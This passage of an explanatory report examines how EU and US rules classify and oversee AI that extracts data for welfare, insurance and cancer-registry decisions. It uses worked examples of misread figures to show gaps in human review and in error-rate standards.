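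Suppose a welfare office uses software to copy monthly pay from scanned payslips into a database, and a caseworker then decides whether the applicant qualifies. The copying looks like a narrow procedural task, which would exempt it from high-risk classification. But if the office adds a second AI system that estimates eligibility from the database, the two count as one system under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) if their joint output materially influences the decision. The copying software then loses its exemption, even though it hasn't changed. This makes sense because if it reads €1,340 as €1,840, the second system may reject someone who qualifies.

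Under the draft guidelines, a procedural function linked to a high-risk system stays exempt only if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Read literally, that could rule out an exemption for extracting almost any useful field from a benefits application. The guidelines are less clear about a payslip reader that feeds a fixed-rule calculator, which may not itself count as AI.

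Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission holds that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and matters only as evidence that its task is narrow or preparatory. The exemption for such tasks doesn't cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics or behaviour. Predicting from a salary whether someone will repay a loan is profiling, but copying the salary is not. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, a provider that relies on the exemption has to document its assessment and register the system.

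Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require someone to confirm each result, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

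A confidence threshold could be compatible with Article 14 if the oversight suits the risk. But reviewers can't override errors in auto-approved entries they never see. An office that auto-approved payslip figures would have trouble showing that its oversight worked unless it audited those figures.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version.

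### Automatic approval and automatic refusal in US health insurance

US health insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, forbids AI software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that determination. A 2025 Texas law forbids automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, require a suitable health professional to review a case before the plan refuses care as medically unnecessary.

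The bans on automatic denial treat wrongful refusals more strictly than wrongful approvals. A wrongful refusal may leave a patient without care, while the insurer usually pays for a wrongful approval. In terms of the cost rule, the bans set the threshold for automatic refusal above 1, which no confidence score can reach. They don't limit automatic approvals, so an insurer can choose a threshold for those. California's law is slightly ambiguous about approvals, because its sentence reserving determinations of medical necessity to clinicians doesn't mention refusals specifically.

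An insurer could use this asymmetry to approve the clear cases automatically and send everything else to clinicians. Even when the software gives 99% confidence that a request fails the criteria, it must still pass the request on. Most requests in the clinicians' queue would then look weak, and the clinicians might come to expect a refusal before reading the file. The law requires a qualified person to make the decision, but it doesn't prevent that person from relying too heavily on what the software has prepared.

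A data entry error can shape the decision before the clinician sees the case. Suppose an insurer pays for a back operation only after six weeks of physiotherapy. A clinic faxes a request stating that the patient has completed eight weeks, but the extraction software reads the 8 as a 3, with a confidence score of 0.98, and enters three weeks in the database. A licensed physician makes the decision, as the law requires. The physician reads the summary and applies the rule correctly, but refuses the operation because of a number that nobody checked.

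The opposite mistake, reading three weeks as eight, could lead to an automatic approval, and the patient would have no reason to complain. Appeals would therefore miss these errors, as well as wrong refusals that patients accept. An audit has to include both approved and refused requests to measure how often the software misreads them. The insurer can reduce the risk of a wrong refusal with little effort by showing the physician the original fax beside each value on which the decision depends.

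California's ban also doesn't cover an insurer's refusal for reasons other than medical necessity, such as a lapsed plan or a group number that doesn't match. It wouldn't protect a patient who was refused because software had recorded the wrong group number.

### The official risk category of the cancer-registry tool

The US government also sorts its own AI systems by risk. *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, a listing from the Department of Health and Human Services, covers the project behind the software that codes pathology reports for cancer registries. A copy saved in July 2025 lists the system as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. The government has since replaced those two categories with a single one, "high-impact".

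HHS doesn't explain its answer, but the likely reason is that the codes are for statistics, while doctors treat patients from the original reports. The classification concerns how the output is used and isn't evidence that the codes are accurate. If a hospital used the same codes to decide whom to call back for tests, the answer should change, even though the software and its error rate would be the same.

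The entry describes the software's confidence score as "relative" and says it can help tune accuracy. It contains no threshold or error rate.

### Who sets the acceptable error rate

None of these rules contains a maximum error rate for auto-approved data. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, and the provider has to declare that level in the instructions. Figures such as the National Cancer Institute's 97%, or the 98% for letters in the 2000 census, came from the organisations that wanted the data.

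Annex 22 comes closest to setting a limit, by requiring software to do at least as well as the process it replaces. The standard therefore depends on past performance, so a factory whose clerks get 3% of temperatures wrong could accept software that one with a 0.5% error rate would have to reject, even if both make the same medicine. An expert in the process must approve the criteria before testing, and could insist on a stricter limit where a wrong value might harm a patient.

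Organisations also have to decide how many approved records to audit and how often, because the draft annex calls only for regular monitoring and sufficient test data. They must also set their own standard for the quality of human review. Drapeau recommends testing whether reviewers can find particular kinds of error, such as a changed fact or an invented reference, under realistic time pressure. None of the rules covered here sets a pass mark for such a test, so a company could have a person clear every output, as the FDA told Purolea to do, and still not know what share of errors that person catches.
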